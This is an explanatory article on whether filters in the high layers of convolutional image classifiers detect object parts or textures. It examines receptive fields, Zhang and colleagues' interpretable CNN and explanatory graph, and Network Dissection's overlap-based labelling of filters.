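# Do the higher layers of convolutional networks represent object parts or textures?

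## What filters, parts, textures and noise are

A convolutional neural network is a program that classifies images by passing them through a series of layers, each made up of small learned pattern detectors called filters. During training, the network classifies large numbers of labelled photographs, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the filters slightly to reduce the errors. Nobody specifies what each filter should detect, so researchers have to work it out afterwards. They disagree most about the high layers, which are the last convolutional layers before the part of the network that chooses a class. Some think the filters there represent object parts such as heads and wheels, while others think they respond largely to textures such as fur and stripes.

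Whether a filter responds to parts or textures matters when explaining a network's decision. Someone told that a network identified a zebra by recognising its head will expect it to succeed whenever the head is visible. If the filter behind that explanation responds to stripes instead, the network may miss a muddy zebra or mistake a striped sofa for one, and a person relying on the explanation would not expect either error.

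### From image to feature map

A filter in the first layer is a small grid of numbers called weights. The network lays this grid over one patch of an image, multiplies each pixel value by the weight that falls on it, and adds up the products. The sum is high where the patch resembles the pattern in the weights. In most designs, the network replaces a negative sum with zero. It repeats this calculation across the whole image, and the resulting grid of responses, one for each position, is the filter's feature map. For a photograph of a zebra standing in grass, the feature map of a filter that responds to vertical edges between dark and light would be high along many of the stripes and close to zero in the sky.

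Filters in the second layer work the same way, but their input is the first layer's feature maps. Each filter has weights for all of those maps, so it can respond to combinations, such as two edges that meet at an angle. The network also shrinks the maps between some layers. Pooling does this by replacing each small block of neighbouring responses with a single number, often the largest. A filter also produces a smaller map if its stride, the size of the steps it moves in, is more than one position. AlexNet, a widely studied network from 2012, has five convolutional layers. In the version that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues examined in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), the first layer produces 96 maps of 55 by 55 responses, and the fifth produces 256 maps of 13 by 13, which pooling reduces to 6 by 6.

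Each response in those small maps depends on a large area of the photograph. The region of the input image that can affect one response is the receptive field of that response, and Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width for a network with a single path from input to output:

$$r = 1 + (k_1 - 1) + (k_2 - 1)\,s_1 + (k_3 - 1)\,s_1 s_2 + \dots + (k_L - 1)\,s_1 s_2 \cdots s_{L-1}$$

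Here $L$ is the number of layers, $k_1$ is the width of the filter or pooling block in the first layer, $s_1$ is that layer's stride, and so on. Two layers of filters three pixels wide, both with stride one, give a receptive field of 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 pixels. If a pooling layer with blocks of two and a stride of two comes between them, the field grows to 1 + 2 + 1 + 4 = 8, because each step in the pooled map spans two pixels of the image. Strides multiply from layer to layer, so the field grows quickly. Araujo, Norris and Sim give 195 pixels for AlexNet, 212 for the deeper VGG-16 and 483 for ResNet-50 (2015). The field can be larger than the input, as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes.

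These widths are upper limits on the size of the features that a unit can extract (*Should You Go Deeper?*, 2021). In practice, most of the influence on a unit's response comes from the middle of its receptive field. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) explains that this happens because a central pixel can affect the response along many paths through the layers, while a pixel at the edge can do so along very few. For simplified networks of $n$ similar layers, the paper shows that influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve. The width of that curve grows with $\sqrt{n}$ while the full field grows with $n$, so the share of the field that has much influence shrinks as layers are added.

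Zhou and colleagues measured how much of the image a filter responds to in trained networks by covering a patch of 11 by 11 pixels at about 5,000 positions in each image and recording how much the filter's response changed. After the first pooling layer, the measured field was about 18 pixels wide, compared with 19 in theory. After the last pooling layer, it was about 70 pixels wide, compared with 195 in theory, so it covered roughly an eighth of the theoretical area.

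Even with the smaller figure, it can be unclear what caused a response. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, point out that the theoretical receptive field in a high layer is always square and usually much larger than a part such as an ear, and that the part may be far from its centre. A square around the zebra's ear, for example, also includes mane, cheek and many stripes.

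### Parts, textures, local shape and noise

Suppose one high-layer filter's feature map for the zebra photograph has three activation peaks, which are positions where the response is higher than at neighbouring positions. One peak is on the head, one on the striped flank and one on a patch of grass.

An object part, such as the head, is a region that people name and that has a characteristic shape and place on the object. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues define semantic parts as regions of an object that humans can interpret, such as the wheel and the leg. Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017) add that parts have specific shapes while textures lack clear contours. Their paper, *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, introduced a network trained to tie each high-layer filter to one part. Defining parts by name excludes regions that have no name but may still help recognition. Zhou and colleagues observe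 that the eyes, nose and mouth are functional parts of a face that happen to have names, and that the regions most useful for recognition might be different ones. For example, a filter could respond reliably to the strip between a zebra's eye and the base of its ear, which no list of parts would include.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, define texture as an image region with spatially stationary statistics. In such a region, small windows cut from anywhere contain much the same mix of colours, edges and spacings, whatever the region's outline. The flank roughly fits this definition, but the head does not, because a window over the eye looks nothing like a window over the muzzle.

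Shape can be local or global. Local shape is the arrangement of edges within a small patch, such as the fork where two stripes join or the curve of a nostril. Global shape is the form of the whole object, which for Geirhos and colleagues includes both the silhouette and the inner contours that describe the object's three-dimensional form. Textures can contain local shape. In an example from Geirhos and colleagues, one bottle is an object with an outline, but people perceive many bottles side by side as a texture. Similarly, a filter may respond to the exact curve of a stripe, which is local shape, and carry no information about the animal's outline.

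The peak on the grass may be a noise activation, meaning a response that doesn't correspond to any pattern that recurs across images, but a single photograph cannot establish this. If the same filter responds to grass in a hundred other photographs, it is detecting grass, which could well help a network to recognise zebras. Researchers call an activation noise when they have searched for a recurring pattern and not found one, so a more thorough search could show that the label is wrong.

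A filter may also be mixed, responding strongly to several unrelated patterns. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a filter that responds to both the head and the leg of a cat. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) call such filters polysemantic. They describe one in GoogLeNet, an image classifier also known as InceptionV1, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They reject the idea that some subtle resemblance connects the three, because images synthesised to excite the filter show whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things. All three patterns recur, so none of them is noise. Testing the filter only on photographs of animals would not reveal its response to cars.

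The same region of an image can be both a part and a texture. A zebra's flank, for example, is a body part between the shoulder and hip, but it also has a repeating pattern of stripes. A filter that responds most strongly there could depend on the body part, the stripes or both. One way to test this would be to compare the filter's responses to a striped curtain and to a zebra-shaped animal with a plain coat.

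Conversely, a network could detect an object part without using the object's global shape. Geirhos and colleagues discuss BagNets, networks whose receptive fields other researchers restricted to at most 33 by 33 pixels. Such a network cannot take in the outline of a bird that fills the photograph, but a beak may fit inside a single patch, where the network could detect it by local shape alone. A beak is a part by any ordinary definition, so evidence that a network ignores global shape is weaker evidence than it first appears that the network doesn't represent parts.

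### Three questions about one filter

The statement "this filter represents zebra heads" can mean that the filter responds to zebra heads, that the network's decision depends on them, or that a person interprets the filter as representing them. Each claim needs its own evidence, and one can be true when another is false.

To learn what a filter responds to, researchers compare its feature maps with regions that people have labelled, test it as a detector of a given part, or collect and synthesise images that excite it. Most of this evidence is correlational. Since nearly every zebra has stripes, a filter that detects stripes will also score well as a zebra detector on ordinary photographs. Olah and colleagues remark that the field lacks clear language for the difference between an object detector and "a texture detector highly correlated with an object". The two are also hard to tell apart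 in practice. In Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's *Feature Visualization* (2017), one filter's synthesised image suggested the top of a dog's head, but the filter responded mainly to fur, and a spoon of similar colour and texture also excited it.

To find out what a network's decision depends on, researchers have to change the image or switch off a filter and see whether the score for the class changes. A filter might respond to the head in every zebra photograph and still contribute almost nothing to the "zebra" score. Google Research's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* acknowledges that its team's earlier pictures of what neurons detect left out how those neurons connect to what the network does.

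Zhou and colleagues removed labelled objects from images of scenes one at a time, always the one whose removal lowered the correct score least, until the network misclassified the image. The bed remained in 87% of the bedroom images. *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (Zhang and Zhu, 2018) describes a less reassuring result. Masking the mouth, or pasting in a different one, did not significantly change the score of a network that judged whether a face wore lipstick. Both tests identify image regions but not the filters involved, and the bedroom test does not show whether the network needed the outline of the bed or the look of its blankets.

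How a person interprets a filter depends on the person as well as the filter, and the way to study it is to ask people. Zhou and colleagues showed paid online workers the 60 image regions that activated a filter most strongly. The workers named the common theme in their own words and marked the regions that did not fit it. The share of regions that fit measures how well the name covers the set, but not whether it describes the property the filter responds to. If all 60 regions show zebra heads, "head" and "stripes" both fit every region, and a worker will probably write whichever comes to mind first.

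Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues examined both how much each filter contributed to the network's decisions and whether it matched a part that people can name. The few filters that did most to identify a class were far more likely than the rest to match such a part. The team suggests that this may be why earlier researchers, who inspected a handful of filters by eye, got the impression that parts were common.

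### From edges to objects

That impression fitted an older account of how the layers build on one another. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), the blog post that announced the article of the same name, describes a network that starts with edges and uses them to build textures, then patterns, then object parts. LeCun and colleagues had written in 2015 that intermediate layers recognise parts of familiar objects and that later layers detect objects as combinations of those parts. Geirhos and colleagues quote that passage and call the general idea the shape hypothesis. They contrast it with a texture hypothesis, which holds that textures matter more than global shape.

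The synthesised images for GoogLeNet follow the sequence up to a point. In the appendix to *Feature Visualization*, the filters of two early layers show textures that become more complex but stay very local, and the next layer, which follows a pooling step, shows the first parts, including dog eyes. Some of this progression comes from the architecture alone, because receptive fields grow with depth and a filter can only detect a larger pattern once it fits inside the receptive field. This growth does not explain why the larger patterns should be parts, since a broad stretch of stripes fills a high-layer receptive field just as well as a head does.

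## The 2018 argument that high layers encode parts

Zhang and colleagues based the interpretable CNN, which they presented in 2018, on the view that high layers detect parts. They thought that ordinary networks learn parts but that one filter responds to several of them. To fix this, they retrained the network so that each high-layer filter responds to a single part of one kind of object, without anyone marking where the parts are.

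### The premises

The argument has six steps, and some have much better support than others.

1. A filter can represent objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials or colours. Zhang and colleagues cite this list from Network Dissection, a 2017 method by Bau and colleagues that names filters by comparing their responses with labelled image regions.
2. Those six kinds reduce to two. Objects and parts both count as part patterns, and scenes, textures, materials and colours all count as textures. The team assumes this.
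3. Filters in low layers usually represent simple textures, while filters in high layers are more likely to represent parts. The introduction states this without a source, and a later section credits it to Bau and colleagues.
4. An ordinary high-layer filter may mix several patterns, such as an animal's head and its tail. The team illustrates this with feature maps and tests it indirectly, by checking how well ordinary filters match labelled parts.
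5. A shape that appears repeatedly on different regions of an object is more likely to be a low-level texture than a part. The team says openly that it assumes this.
6. A filter trained to respond in one place, on objects of one category, will therefore come to represent a part. The team tests this, and the retrained filters scored higher than ordinary ones in almost every comparison.

The second premise groups unlike things together. A filter that responds to a whole zebra counts as a part filter, and one that responds to kitchens counts as a texture filter, although a kitchen's sink and cupboards look nothing alike. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), an extended version of the 2018 paper, keeps the grouping on the grounds that only objects and parts have specific contours. That still leaves only two categories, with none for local shape, so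 a filter that doesn't look like a texture detector counts as a part detector by default.

The third premise compares high layers with low layers. If a tenth of the filters in a high layer detected parts and none in the low layers did, high-layer filters would be "more likely" to represent parts, but most of them would still represent something else.

The fourth premise matters most for the argument about ordinary networks. In the 2019 paper, Zhang and colleagues conclude that each filter in a traditional network usually represents a mixture of parts and textures. So the main proponents of part filters did not think that ordinary high-layer filters were clean part detectors. Their experiments mainly show what a network does after special training, which is weak evidence about what it did before.

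### Templates and the mask

Zhang and colleagues modified AlexNet and three VGG networks. In each, they applied their method to every filter in the top convolutional layer, then added another layer of the same kind above it. They started from weights learned on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs and continued training on photographs of animals, cropped to each target animal's bounding box. In this further training, they used only the animals' categories as labels.

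The method compares each feature map with a set of templates. A template is a grid the same size as the map, and it describes the ideal response when the filter's part is at one particular position. For a map of $n$ by $n$ cells, the value of the template in a cell that lies $d$ steps from that position, counting only horizontal and vertical steps, is

$$t = \tau \cdot \max\left(1 - \frac{\beta d}{n},\; -1\right)$$

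Here $\tau$ is a small constant that sets the scale, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the value falls. The 2018 paper sets $\beta$ to 4. On a map of 14 by 14 cells, each step then lowers the value by 2/7 of $\tau$ until it reaches the minimum. For a position in the middle of the map, the 196 cells divide as follows:

| Steps from the position | Number of cells | Template value, in units of τ |
|---|---|---|
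| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 5/7 |
| 2 | 8 | 3/7 |
| 3 | 12 | 1/7 |
| 4 | 16 | −1/7 |
| 5 | 20 | −3/7 |
| 6 | 24 | −5/7 |
| 7 or more | 111 | −1 |

The network uses the same template as a mask. It finds the strongest response in the feature map, centres the template there, multiplies each response by the template value in the same cell, and replaces negative results with zero. This leaves nonzero responses only within three steps of the centre, in a diamond of 1 + 4 + 8 + 12 = 25 cells, about an eighth of the map. The mask weakens responses more towards the diamond's edge, and the next layer receives only zeros from the other 171 cells.

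The network applies this mask to every image, whether or not the image contains the part. Zhang and colleagues explain in 2019 that the correct labels are unavailable when the network is in use, and that the strength of a filter's response is not a reliable enough sign that its category is present. So if a filter for zebra heads responds weakly to several places on a sofa, the mask still produces one compact blob centred on the strongest response, and this noise can look like a detection.

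Training also uses the templates to score how well a feature map fits. The score is the sum, over all cells, of the response multiplied by the template value. A filter whose only response is a single peak of height 1 scores $\tau$ against the template centred on that peak. A second peak of the same height, at least seven cells away, contributes $-\tau$ and brings the total to zero. A third such peak brings it to $-\tau$. According to the 2019 paper, the templates contain negative values in order to penalise responses away from the main peak.

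Suppose a filter responds to stripes, and a zebra stands side-on so that its flank covers 11 columns and 7 rows of the map. The filter responds with a strength of 1 in all 77 of those cells, and very slightly more strongly in the central one. The 25 cells of the diamond contribute 9 to the score and the other 52 contribute about −28.6, for a total of about −19.6, so the loss heavily penalises this pattern of responses. But the mask discards the 52 cells outside the diamond and leaves a neat blob in the middle of the flank.

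A filter that responded only in those same 25 cells, perhaps because it detected something particular to that spot on the body, would score 9. After masking, its feature map would be practically identical to the stripe filter's. Both the 2018 and the 2019 papers use the masked map to determine what a filter represents, and by then the difference between these two filters has disappeared.

### What the loss rewards

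The mask changes what a filter passes on, and the loss is meant to change the filter itself. For a map of 14 by 14 cells there are 197 templates, one for each position and a negative template, with the value $-\tau$ in every cell, for images where the part is absent. With the paper's settings, each of the 197 has the same prior probability. Zhang and colleagues convert the score of a feature map $x$ against a template $T$ into a probability $p(x|T)$, and define the loss of a filter as the negative of the mutual information between its feature maps and the templates:

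$$\text{Loss} = -\sum_{x,\,T} p(x, T)\,\log\frac{p(x, T)}{p(T)\,p(x)}$$

$p(x, T)$ is $p(x|T)$ multiplied by the template's prior probability $p(T)$, and $p(x)$ is the sum of this product over all templates. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is high if a feature map leaves little doubt about which template it fits. If the template could always be determined from the map, the mutual information would reach its maximum, about 7.6 bits for 197 equally likely templates.

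The team rewrites the loss as a constant plus two measures of uncertainty, or entropies:

$$\text{Loss} = -H(\mathbf{T}) + H(\mathbf{T}'|\mathbf{X}) + \sum_x p(\mathbf{T}^+, x)\,H(\mathbf{T}^+|X = x)$$

The constant $H(\mathbf{T})$ is the uncertainty about the template before the feature map is known. The inter-category entropy, $H(\mathbf{T}'|\mathbf{X})$, measures the remaining uncertainty between "present" and "absent", with all 196 positions counted together as "present". It is low if the filter responds clearly to one category and not to the others.

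The last term contains the spatial entropy, which measures the uncertainty about where the part is, given that it is present. This entropy is close to zero if one position fits far better than any other, and one bit if two positions fit equally well and no others come close. Both papers print the formula for this entropy without the minus sign that their derivation requires.

In practice, training uses a simpler calculation. It assigns each filter to the category whose images activate it most. For an image of that category, it takes the position of the strongest response as the location of the part and uses the template centred there. For any other image, it uses the negative template. The adjustment for each cell is proportional to its template value, so the loss pushes responses inside and outside the diamond in opposite directions. The usual classification loss also acts on the filter.

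The two entropies measure which categories a filter responds to and whether it responds in one place. Neither measures what the image contains at the chosen position. The conclusion that a filter represents a part therefore depends entirely on the fifth premise, that parts appear once and textures repeat.

The 2018 experiments used the mask and the loss together, so their separate effects were unclear. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues trained some networks with the mask alone. They measured what share of a filter's response, before masking, fell inside the diamond. For VGG-16 on six kinds of animal, the average was 37% with the mask alone and 57% with both. For a smaller network, VGG-S, the figures were 22% and 41%. Adding the loss concentrated the responses, but even in VGG-16 about 43% of the response fell outside the diamond, where the mask removed it. The striped-flank filter described above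 would have a share of 25 out of 77, or 32%.

The team also measured how much the distance between a filter's strongest response and landmarks such as the head and neck varied across images. In the top layer of VGG-16, the standard deviation of that distance was 13.9% of the image diagonal for the ordinary network, 9.4% with the mask alone and 9.6% with both the mask and the loss. Adding the loss changed the top-layer result by no more than 0.2 percentage points in any of the four designs. It helped more in the lower of the two modified layers of VGG-16, where the corresponding figures were 13.9%, 13.4% and 12.6%. The loss probably made less difference in the top layer because the mask had already reduced that layer's input maps to single blobs, leaving few positions where its own responses could occur.

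The loss had a larger effect on how selective filters were between categories. In one version of VGG-16 with the mask alone, a filter's average peak response was about three times as high on its own category as on the others. With the loss, it was about twelve times as high. This is good evidence that the loss lowers the inter-category entropy, but a filter that detects a texture can also have low inter-category entropy. For example, among the six animals in the test (birds, cats, cows, dogs, horses and sheep), a filter for woolly fleece would respond mostly to sheep.

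### Parts that repeat and textures that don't

The fifth premise fits many ordinary parts poorly, because they come in pairs or larger sets. In a photograph of a car taken from the side, the wheels might be eight cells apart on the feature map. A filter that responded equally to both would score zero, although most people would call it a good wheel detector. A filter for horses' legs would score 1 + 3/7 − 2, or −4/7, if the two front legs were two cells apart and the two hind legs at least seven cells further back. The loss would penalize a striped flank far more, but it treats the difference between a set of legs and a coat of stripes as one of degree.

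Zhang and colleagues anticipate the objection with the example of eyes. They suggest that two filters may represent the left and right eyes separately, because the contexts of the two eyes "are symmetric, but not the same". A high-layer filter does take in enough of the image for this to work. It could respond to an eye with the nose on one side and ignore the mirror image.

The reply explains how a network could represent paired parts under the new loss, but not why a filter that responds to both eyes should count as a texture detector. It also works only if the parts have different surroundings, which are nearly the same for the middle wheels of a long goods train or the legs of a centipede.

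The experiments also don't check whether filters specialize in this way. When scoring, the 2018 paper merges a bird's left and right legs into one part and includes both eyes in the head. All 37 categories in the tests are animals, which the team chose because their flexible bodies make parts harder to locate, so the tests include no wheels or windows. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues labeled the filters of several networks by hand and gave the label "eye" to 55.8% of those in the network for cats. The published labels don't distinguish left from right.

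The premise can also fail when a texture occurs in only one place. A filter that responds to long, shaggy hair would respond to the mane of a lion, one of the animals in the tests, and very little to the short coat on the rest of its body. Its responses would form one compact region on one category of animal, at a steady distance from the head, so it would satisfy both entropy terms and look stable when measured against landmarks. Testing the filter on a photograph of a shaggy rug would show that it detects the texture of the hair, but a test set of animals with labelled parts contains no such photographs.

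Other results of the hand-naming suggest that this problem arises in practice. "Torso" was the label for 75% of the filters in the network for horses and 52% of those in the network for sheep, compared with 3.8% for cats. A torso seen from the side is mostly coat, and the mask reduces any response to that coat to a single blob somewhere on the body. A person who sees the blob on the torso in image after image would reasonably write "torso". That label is correct about the location, but it doesn't show whether the filter detects a shape or the texture of the coat. The labels for cats, mostly "eye" and "nose & mouth", are harder to explain by texture alone, since those regions have distinctive local shapes.

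### The explanatory graph

The interpretable CNN requires retraining, so it cannot reveal what an ordinary network already contains. To study that, the group developed a method that leaves the network unchanged, which Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2018) describe in *Interpreting CNN Knowledge Via An Explanatory Graph*. They assume that an ordinary filter's feature map has several activation peaks, some caused by object parts and others by background noise, and their method tries to separate these peaks.

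The method uses the positions of peaks in filter responses to identify which peaks correspond to object parts. The team reasons that if a peak corresponds to a part, other filters should respond to neighbouring pieces of the same part, and the distances between these responses should stay roughly constant across images. For instance, the filter that responds to a horse's ear should have its peak just above that of a filter that responds to the face. The method therefore builds a graph in which each node is one recurring pattern of one filter, linked to patterns in the layer above. For VGG-16, the graph covers four layers and allows 20 or 40 patterns for each filter.

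The construction begins at the top layer and works down. At each layer, the method treats a feature map as a scatter of points, with more points where the response is stronger, and asks which pattern best explains each point. For a point at position $p$, the fit of pattern $V$ is

$$P(p|V) = \gamma \prod_{V'} \mathcal{N}(p\,|\,\mu_{V' \to V},\, \sigma_{V'}^2)^{1/M}$$

Each $V'$ is one of the $M = 15$ linked patterns in the layer above. The bell curve $\mathcal{N}$ is centred on $\mu_{V' \to V}$, the position of $V$ expected from where $V'$ was found in this image. The constant $\gamma$ only sets the scale. An ear pattern, for example, gets a high value just above the face and a low one near the hooves. The method repeatedly adjusts the expected positions and the choice of links until the patterns fit the training images as well as possible.

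One extra component has no expected position. Its value is the same everywhere, so it accounts for any response too far from the patterns' expected positions. Zhang and colleagues call this a dummy component and intend it for noisy activations.

This means that "noise" can include responses to a recurring pattern. For example, a filter might respond to grass in every photograph of a horse, sometimes beside the legs and sometimes behind the back. The dummy component would account for much of this response because the grass's position relative to the horse varies. By contrast, a filter that responds to stripes all over a zebra's flank does so in much the same region of every side-on photograph. The model could cover that region with several of the filter's 20 patterns and treat each as a separate part.

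The method has a further weakness in the top layer, the layer this debate is about. It has no layer above it, so the method describes each pattern there by a single expected position in the image. The photographs are cropped around the animal, so heads and legs appear in roughly similar places, but a "part" in this layer is still only a response that tends to occur in the same area of the crop.

In VGG-16, the distance between a pattern in the graph and landmarks on birds varied by 6.4% of the image diagonal, compared with 14.0% for raw filters. Some of this improvement results from the method itself, which selects patterns for their steady positions.

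A more demanding test used three labelled heads per category to locate heads in new photographs. On birds, the average error was 0.086 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.092 for an earlier method from the same group, which used part labels to select its patterns, and 0.233 for the best of the other methods. This shows that the responses in an ordinary network, taken together, contain good information about where the head is. But the procedure used a tenth of all the patterns in the graph, so the result doesn't show that any single filter represents a head. Patterns on the neck, the back or even the background could help to locate one.

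### Limits that the team acknowledges

*Explanatory Graphs for CNNs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018), an extended version of this work, describes the leftover peaks as "background noises or textural patterns", where the earlier paper mentions background noise. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also concede in the conclusion that it is still difficult to separate textural patterns from a network's filters. Since the dummy component works exactly as before, the method was already grouping some textures with noise, and the number of peaks in that group cannot show how much texture the network encodes.

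The interpretable CNN has a similar gap. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues left to future work both filters for textures that distinguish a category and filters for parts that several categories share. In describing the texture filters this way, they conceded that some textures help a network tell categories apart. By 2019, they were listing as a drawback that the interpretable CNN is not suitable for encoding textures.

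They left out residual networks in both papers because skip connections make it harder to say what any one filter represents. These connections add the input of a group of layers to its output, so a single feature map can contain the patterns of several filters. The explanatory graph did cover residual networks with 50 and 152 layers, so the evidence for residual networks concerns patterns extracted from filters, not filters trained to respond to one part.

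The 2019 paper restates the loss in terms of the locations of parts, but still calculates it with the same templates. It lets $\beta$ vary around 4 during training, and makes the comparison with ordinary networks fairer by giving them an extra layer too. It also states assumptions that the 2018 paper leaves mostly implicit. Each image must contain only one object, because two zebras would give a head filter two peaks. Different categories must not share parts, so the eyes of dogs and cats have to look different in context. Each filter serves one category, so a layer with 512 filters would have too few for a thousand categories.

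In 2019, Zhang and colleagues also measured how much they had to alter photographs of birds, using small changes designed to mislead a network, before it gave a wrong answer. Slightly smaller changes were enough to mislead interpretable networks than ordinary ones. For VGG-M, the average change was 0.00243 for the interpretable network and 0.00302 for the ordinary one, with a spread of about 0.0012 in each case. The gap was even smaller for VGG-16. The team attributed the difference to interpretable networks encoding only parts and ignoring textures. But the experiment never varied texture separately from shape, and the interpretable networks could be easier to mislead simply because their masks discard most of each feature map.

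## Scoring filters by their overlap with labelled regions

Zhang and colleagues relied on one kind of measurement to claim both that high layers of ordinary networks tend to contain part filters and that the retrained filters of the interpretable CNN match parts better. People first outline heads, legs, beds and so on in photographs. Researchers then find where in each photograph a filter responds strongly and calculate how much that area overlaps an outlined region.

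### How Network Dissection labels a filter

The method that Zhang and colleagues cited comes from *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017). They measure how well each filter outlines a single concept. To test many concepts, they merged five collections of labelled images into one, called Broden, which covers 1,197 objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. One pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's left front leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". The team dropped words for position, so all four legs share one label.

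The procedure for each filter has five steps:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the filter's feature maps.
2. Find the level that only the strongest 0.5% of the filter's responses exceed, counting every position in every image.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the labelled image, interpolating between neighbouring responses, and mark the area above that level as active.
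4. For each concept, calculate the intersection over union (IoU) of the active area and the labelled area.
5. If the highest IoU is above 0.04, count the filter as a detector of that concept. Give it only that label, even if other concepts also pass.

The IoU of filter $k$ with concept $c$ is a single figure for the whole collection:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

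$M_k$ is the filter's active area in an image and $L_c$ is the area labelled with the concept. The sums cover only images that have labels of the same type as $c$, so the score for a part excludes images without part labels.

An IoU of 0.04 is a loose match, since two regions of equal size reach it if they share about 8% of their area. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, a critique from 2023, objects that the threshold is surprisingly low and that Bau and colleagues don't explain it. It adds that only a small fraction of filters reach the threshold even in ResNet, the network with the best results.

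A low IoU threshold is partly unavoidable because the active area is small. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 169 responses per image, so the 0.5% rule leaves less than one active position per image on average. If a concept covers 10% of the pixels and a filter's active area covers 0.5%, the IoU cannot exceed 0.05 even if every active pixel lies on the concept. Bau and colleagues report that changing the IoU threshold changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. Any claim about how many filters represent parts therefore depends on the threshold chosen.

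### Objects, parts and textures by layer

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) give more detailed results in the journal version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. They sorted the filters of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes, such as kitchens and coasts. They counted only the filters whose description people had agreed on, whether or not the filter passed the IoU threshold.

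| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All filters | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| With an agreed description | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |

Colours and textures account for nearly all the described filters in the first layer but only 35 of the 194 described filters in the fifth. This drop supports the claim that high layers differ from low ones. But parts make up only 16 of the fifth layer's 256 filters, about 6%, and textures outnumber them. The number of object filters increases most with depth. The counts support "part patterns" only if that group includes objects, as Zhang and colleagues assumed. Objects and parts together account for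 130 filters, about half the layer. The rest are 64 filters for colours, textures, materials and scenes, and 62 without an agreed description.

This network classified scenes, and objects are the parts of a scene, as a bed is part of a bedroom. A network trained to classify objects might therefore have more filters for parts of objects. The count of parts may also be too low for reasons that Zhou, Bau and colleagues list. Broden has no label for some things that a filter might detect, such as the corner of a room. A filter for something narrower than any label, such as the leg of a wooden stool, would get a low IoU with "chair" and might not count.

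The mix of detectors also depends on training. Networks that learned from tasks without human labels, such as adding colour to grey photographs, developed many texture detectors and relatively few object detectors. The scene network had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors when it was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training.

One experiment in the journal paper suggests that an object label can hide a response to colour or texture. The team took a network trained on objects, trained it further on scenes, and examined 117 high-layer filters whose labels changed. They judged the old and new concepts to be similar in shape for 47 filters, in texture for 31 and in colour for 18. One filter went from white dogs to waterfalls, and its best labels in between were "white" and "crystalline". It may have responded to something pale and streaky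 all along, although training could also have changed what it detected.

### How well the labels hold up

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed paid online raters 15 images for each filter, with the most active patches highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of the patches. In the fifth layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of descriptions written by people. They accepted a smaller share of the automatic labels in lower layers, from 37% in the first to 59% in the fourth. These figures exclude filters without an agreed description. If the 71% applies to 194 filters, raters accepted the automatic labels for about 138 of the layer's 256 filters, or 54%.

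The journal version breaks the result down by type. In the fifth layer, raters accepted 75% of both the part labels and the object labels, but only 39% of the texture labels. They accepted 96% of the human-written descriptions of the same texture filters, so these filters did have a pattern that people could recognise, but the automatic label often missed it. The method labelled one filter "chequered" where people had written "windows", which adds a texture to the counts where people saw an object. It made the opposite mistake with another filter, which it labelled "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines". Without a tally of both kinds of mistake, it is hard to know whether the table overstates or understates the number of textures.

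Zhou, Bau and colleagues also tested whether labels belong to individual filters or only to the layer as a whole. They replaced the 256 filters in the fifth layer with 256 random mixtures of them, using a rotation that preserves all the information in the layer. The number of different concepts that had a detector fell by 80%. They then retrained the classifying layers of a similar network with and without the rotation, and accuracy was almost the same, at 51.7% and 51.9%.

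This is good evidence that individual filters match human concepts more often than arbitrary mixtures of filters do. It doesn't favour parts over textures, because a filter that matches "striped" adds as much to the count as one that matches "leg". The comparison also showed the value of measuring overlap on the whole collection, because one mixture appeared to be a consistent head detector in the images that activated it most, yet its IoU was lower than that of the best single filter.

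The 0.5% rule matters more for the question of parts and textures. As the team loosened it to count weaker responses, more filters received labels for general properties such as colours and textures. At 0.5%, one filter matched paintings and another matched horses, but at looser settings the best label for both was the colour brown. A filter can therefore respond most strongly to horses and more weakly to brown things in general, and the next layer receives all of those responses, not just the top 0.5%.

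### Textures labelled only for whole images

In Broden, people outlined objects and parts, but each texture label applies to an entire image. This difference favours textures in some ways and parts in others when the two are compared.

This scoring method helps texture filters because an active area anywhere in an image labelled "striped" lies entirely within the labelled region. A filter for ears has to respond at the ear, but its feature map is coarse. If an ear is 16 pixels square and the filter's active area is the same size but 8 pixels too far right and 8 too low, the two share 64 pixels out of a combined 448, an IoU of 0.14. Zhou, Bau and colleagues acknowledge that the enlarged maps can be out of place by a few pixels.

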